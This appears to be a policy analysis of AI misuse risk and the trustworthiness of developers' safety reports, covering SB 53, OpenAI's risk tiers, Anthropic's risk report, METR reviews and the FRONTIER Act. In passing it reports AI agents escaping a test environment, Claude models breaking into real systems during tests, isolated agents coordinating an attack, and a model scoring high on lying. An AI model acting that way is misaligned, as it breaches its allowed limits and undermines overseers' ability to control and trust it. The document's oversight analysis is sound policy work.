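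Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems right for most fraud and hacking, where attacks are frequent and defenders can learn from the ones that succeed. It is less convincing for attacks so destructive that even the first must be prevented. For these, a developer has to treat a model's ability to help an attacker as a danger in itself, even though testing can't show who will use that ability or how.

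### Open weights

Monitoring and bans depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can run the model privately, remove its refusals and ignore later improvements to its safeguards.

A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform capable of monitoring about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned his account, which stopped Claude from helping with further development. But the finished platform used AI models on the agency's own computers, so the ban had no effect on them.

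Before publishing a model's weights, a developer needs to know what the model can do without refusals, and what it can do after someone has trained it further on dangerous material. The developer of a hosted model can partly rely on monitoring to answer these questions after release. Publishing weights also requires a larger safety margin, because better tools may make the model more dangerous years later, when the developer can't withdraw it.

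Not every open-weight model needs months of testing. A small model that adds nothing to what people can already download creates little new risk, and open weights let independent researchers examine a model without asking the developer's permission. The extra testing is needed mainly for models that would make a dangerous ability publicly available for the first time.

Developers of open-weight models can at least learn from accidents with hosted ones. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities". Few testers before July 2026 would have thought to check whether hundreds of supposedly isolated agents could find one another and organise an attack. Open-weight developers can now run that test in a sealed environment before releasing a model.

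## Whether the reports can be trusted

Most of what officials and the public know about a new model's dangers comes from the company that wants to sell it. The developer picks the tests, sets the danger levels, decides whether the model has reached them and writes the summary, and it makes more money if the results are reassuring. This can affect the conclusions even if nobody lies. When a test result is unclear, people who have spent months building the model may prefer the more reassuring interpretation.

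Developers also have reasons to be honest. An attack would damage the reputation of a company that had understated the danger, and SB 53 allows penalties for misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But delaying a launch is certain to cost the company money immediately, while the harm from a mistake may never happen and would fall mostly on other people.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Tyler Johnston, founder of the non-profit AI watchdog the Midas Project, said that companies choose their own rules under the law, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It is therefore very hard to catch a company breaking its rules if it promised only to consider a risk rather than to stay within an exact limit.

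A case from before the law took effect shows how useful an exact limit can be to outsiders. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, according to Model Republic's newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Readers could see the problem only because xAI had committed to a number, so a cautious lawyer might now advise a company to leave the number out.

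### What an official can check

An official who has only a summary can check whether the company published it on time, whether it covers every risk named in the company's framework, and whether it contradicts earlier reports. These checks are useful, but they do not show whether the tests were good.

Suppose a summary states that a model scored 30% on a virology test, well below the company's alarm level of 40%. To check this invented result properly, an official would need four things:

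- **Raw results.** These might show that a length limit cut off the model's answers to 25 of the 100 questions. The model got 30 of the other 75 right, which is 40%, so it should have set off the alarm.
- **Test conditions.** The official needs to know which version the company tested, what tools the model had, how many attempts it got and whether its safeguards were on.
- **Access to the model.** With this, the official could run the test again without the length limit, or ask different questions.
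- **Trained staff.** Someone has to know that a length limit can lower a score, and to think of looking for one.

Companies' public documents rarely contain this much. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders usually can't learn the precise conditions of a test, or whether "negative findings were softened or withheld". When a developer gives outsiders private information, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence what they examine and publish.

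Even an exact figure can be uninformative without context. After Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for similar incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, dates and types of test those runs covered. The letter also asked whether the company could confirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones, and Anthropic later found a fourth.

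Of the regulators, the EU's AI Office comes closest to having what it needs, because it receives detailed results and can evaluate a model itself. California's officials receive none of the four things for misuse.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project based its main case against OpenAI on a public document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which is meant to satisfy California and EU rules. The framework describes three tiers of increasing risk for each of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but none for its fourth risk, harmful manipulation.

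In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. According to Forlini, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of the four risks. The Midas Project was especially concerned about loss of control, because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test environment.

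OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. California's attorney general does not appear to have responded publicly to the allegation. If a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

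OpenAI can reasonably argue that its framework never expressly promises to publish the tiers themselves. The framework says the company estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews them before deciding to release a model. It promises to publish only "details" of its assessments, in system cards or elsewhere.

The case against OpenAI is stronger on loss of control. Its framework says that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from this risk, and that it records its results in a document that serves as its transparency report under California's SB 53. That law requires large developers to summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report. Readers should therefore have been able to find a summary, unless OpenAI did not assess the risk, in which case it failed to follow its own framework. OpenAI could reply that it publishes tests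 of self-improvement, which the framework treats as one source of the risk, but a model can escape human control in other ways.

Leaving out the tiers concealed very little about misuse. The top cyber tier has nearly the same wording as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, and the middle tier for weapons closely matches the High level for biology. Since OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, anyone who compared the two documents could work out the cyber tier. The allegation is therefore better evidence that OpenAI may have neglected a legal duty than that it hid the danger of criminals using its models.

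The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, arguing that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the company's framework required for a high cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". In both disputes, OpenAI wrote the rule and then offered the interpretation under which it had complied. An official with the power and expertise to settle such questions could at least stop the company from being the only judge of what it had promised.

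### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a more complicated case, because in it Anthropic made an embarrassing admission about misuse but understated something else. In the 186-page report, which covers February to July, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not been running on conversations with contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of conversations at 133 million.

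Anthropic revised an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that its assessment had relied on a safeguard that was missing for one group of users, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap does not show that any contractor wanted help with a weapon. But an official who read the earlier assessment could not have found the mistake, because the people who wrote it did not know about it either.

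This is the best available example of an unreliable misuse report, and it involved an oversight, not an attempt to deceive. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he would not have expected the company to volunteer so many of its mistakes. He found the report moderately encouraging overall, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version cannot check.

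METR was able to test one part of Anthropic's report, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This part did not concern misuse, but it offers a rare comparison between what a company told the public and what it wrote privately. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

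METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2 and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. METR later studied the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores and estimated the acceleration at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

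The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it hid how close the judgment was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR's review took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR published the review on 5 November, 83 days after Anthropic's report came out. A misuse assessment with a similar delay could easily come too late for officials to influence a release.

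### What companies redact, and why

Anthropic said it removed some passages from its 2025 pilot risk report because they would make misuse more likely, and others because they would reveal business secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. METR saw all the removed text and could comment on whether Anthropic was right to remove it.

The amount of missing text has varied. In a later report, Anthropic removed a whole appendix, leaving only a note in the table of contents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five passages missing from the public version of the February 2026 report. Anthropic changed its redaction policy before the August report, which it also published with redactions. The best-known omission from the public August version is the private estimate of research speed.

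METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to its review of the August report, says that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

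The security argument for redaction is strong in biology. A developer that published the step at which a model's plan for a weapon failed would show attackers what to fix. Even a list of the questions a model answered well could show someone which ideas to pursue. In cybersecurity, secrecy is often needed for less time. Describing an unknown software flaw is dangerous until most users have installed a fix, but the developer can usually publish the description after that. A sensible rule would let companies withhold biological details indefinitely but require them to set a date for releasing most details of software flaws.

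The commercial argument for secrecy is weaker but has some merit. If Anthropic published its best methods for speeding up research, rivals could copy them, and a faster race might leave everyone less time for safety. But the company benefits from keeping those methods secret whether or not secrecy makes anyone safer, so it should not be the only one to judge whether secrecy is justified.

A confidential report to officials would largely answer both arguments, because officials do not build rival models and can keep dangerous details from the public. But officials can leak documents or lose them to hackers, and they may later work for a competitor. Experts in this field change employers often. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of California's law, one contributor has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California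 agency that receives developers' confidential reports.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic suggests an easy way to improve public reports. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's account, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still cannot check the conclusion, but they can tell which parts rely on undisclosed evidence.

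Outside reviewers may depend on the developer for both evidence and permission to publish. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto can be a problem, because readers would not normally hear about a review that the company had suppressed.

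### Who should check

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Bailey, who wrote it for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, regards required transparency as the right start. The practical case for this position is good. Reporting laws cost relatively little, they leave companies free to improve their tests, and they produced the documents that the Midas Project used against OpenAI. An early law with detailed testing rules might have made companies keep using tests that their models had already saturated.

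Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 lacks verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as part of a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. The advocacy group describes the current law better, because California can punish a misleading statement about misuse but does not receive the test results that would reveal one. Singer and colleagues partly accept this, since they want the state to build its capacity for evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents.

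OpenAI also said in August 2026 that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026). Less than three weeks later, the Midas Project accused it of breaking the existing rules.

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to do the checking. They argue that transparency is not enough because many important details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. An auditor would see the private evidence and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors do for company accounts. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including its security and its internal use of models, because a test of one model can miss problems elsewhere, such as the contractors' missing filters.

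The paper proposes four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At Level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At Level 4, they could rule out significant deception. The methods for Levels 3 and 4 do not exist yet, so for now even a good audit would be better at catching mistakes than at exposing a company determined to lie.

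Auditors can have conflicts of interest too, especially if the company pays them and can switch to a friendlier auditor next year. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a public body to oversee the auditors. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that might get more work if audits became compulsory. This is a reason to take the proposed oversight body seriously, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

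### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would turn much of this into federal law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a developer's duties would grow with its size. Large developers would have an independent audit every year and report catastrophic risks to a new official in the Commerce Department. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, whose staff could see unredacted records at any time.

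If the verifiers decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could challenge the order in court.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with a "cyber weapon" and sets no condition about human oversight. It would probably cover a criminal who directs every step of an attack himself, a case SB 53 probably leaves out.

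The test that verifiers would apply is less satisfactory. They would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the summary does not explain how to compare, say, cheaper software with a small chance of a pandemic. Two honest verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk. It targets laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. One national system would be simpler for companies, but if the federal office were weak or short of staff, no state could make up for it. Mowshowitz raised this concern about a leaked Anthropic draft that was a variation on the bill. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, given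 how much state law it would have displaced.

A shortage of qualified people could delay any of these plans. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on similar proposals from OpenAI, warned that outside audits and severe-risk tests depend on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist", including a supply of certified assessors. It expected these to take years to build. For a single case, Congress already has a quicker option, the subpoena. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see what METR could not publish.

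### What each remedy would have caught

The proposals differ most in how they would have handled faults that a company had not noticed or not disclosed. The table compares them on four cases, including SecureBio's finding that refusals were missing from an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Case | Public reports only | Officials who can demand evidence | Yearly audit | Verifier with constant access |
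|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's missing risk tiers | Yes, the Midas Project found them this way | Yes, and they could rule on the dispute | Yes, but perhaps months later | Yes |
| Anthropic's understated research speed | No | Yes, if they asked for the private report | Probably | Yes, METR found it with similar access |
| Filters not running for contractors | No, until Anthropic disclosed it | Only if they checked the filters' records | Probably, if the auditor tested the filters | Probably, and sooner |
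| Missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra | No | Only if they had the model before launch | Probably not, since OpenAI repaired them within weeks | Probably |

Public reports work well when the fault is a discrepancy between two published documents, but they are much less useful for misuse, where the evidence is usually private. Audits are better suited to faults that last, such as filters being off for eleven months. A yearly audit would have had a good chance of ending that outage early, but only if the auditor checked that the filters were running instead of reading a policy that required them.

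Constant access would reveal the most problems, but the government would not necessarily hear about them. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers have to make an urgent referral only when they find an imminent catastrophic risk. The fault in GPT-6.2 Astra would probably not have qualified, because the model's filters still blocked the dangerous requests and OpenAI repaired the refusals before launch. To learn of it, officials would have needed a lower threshold for reporting, such as a duty to tell them within a few days whenever a major safeguard fails a test, even if the developer expects to fix it.
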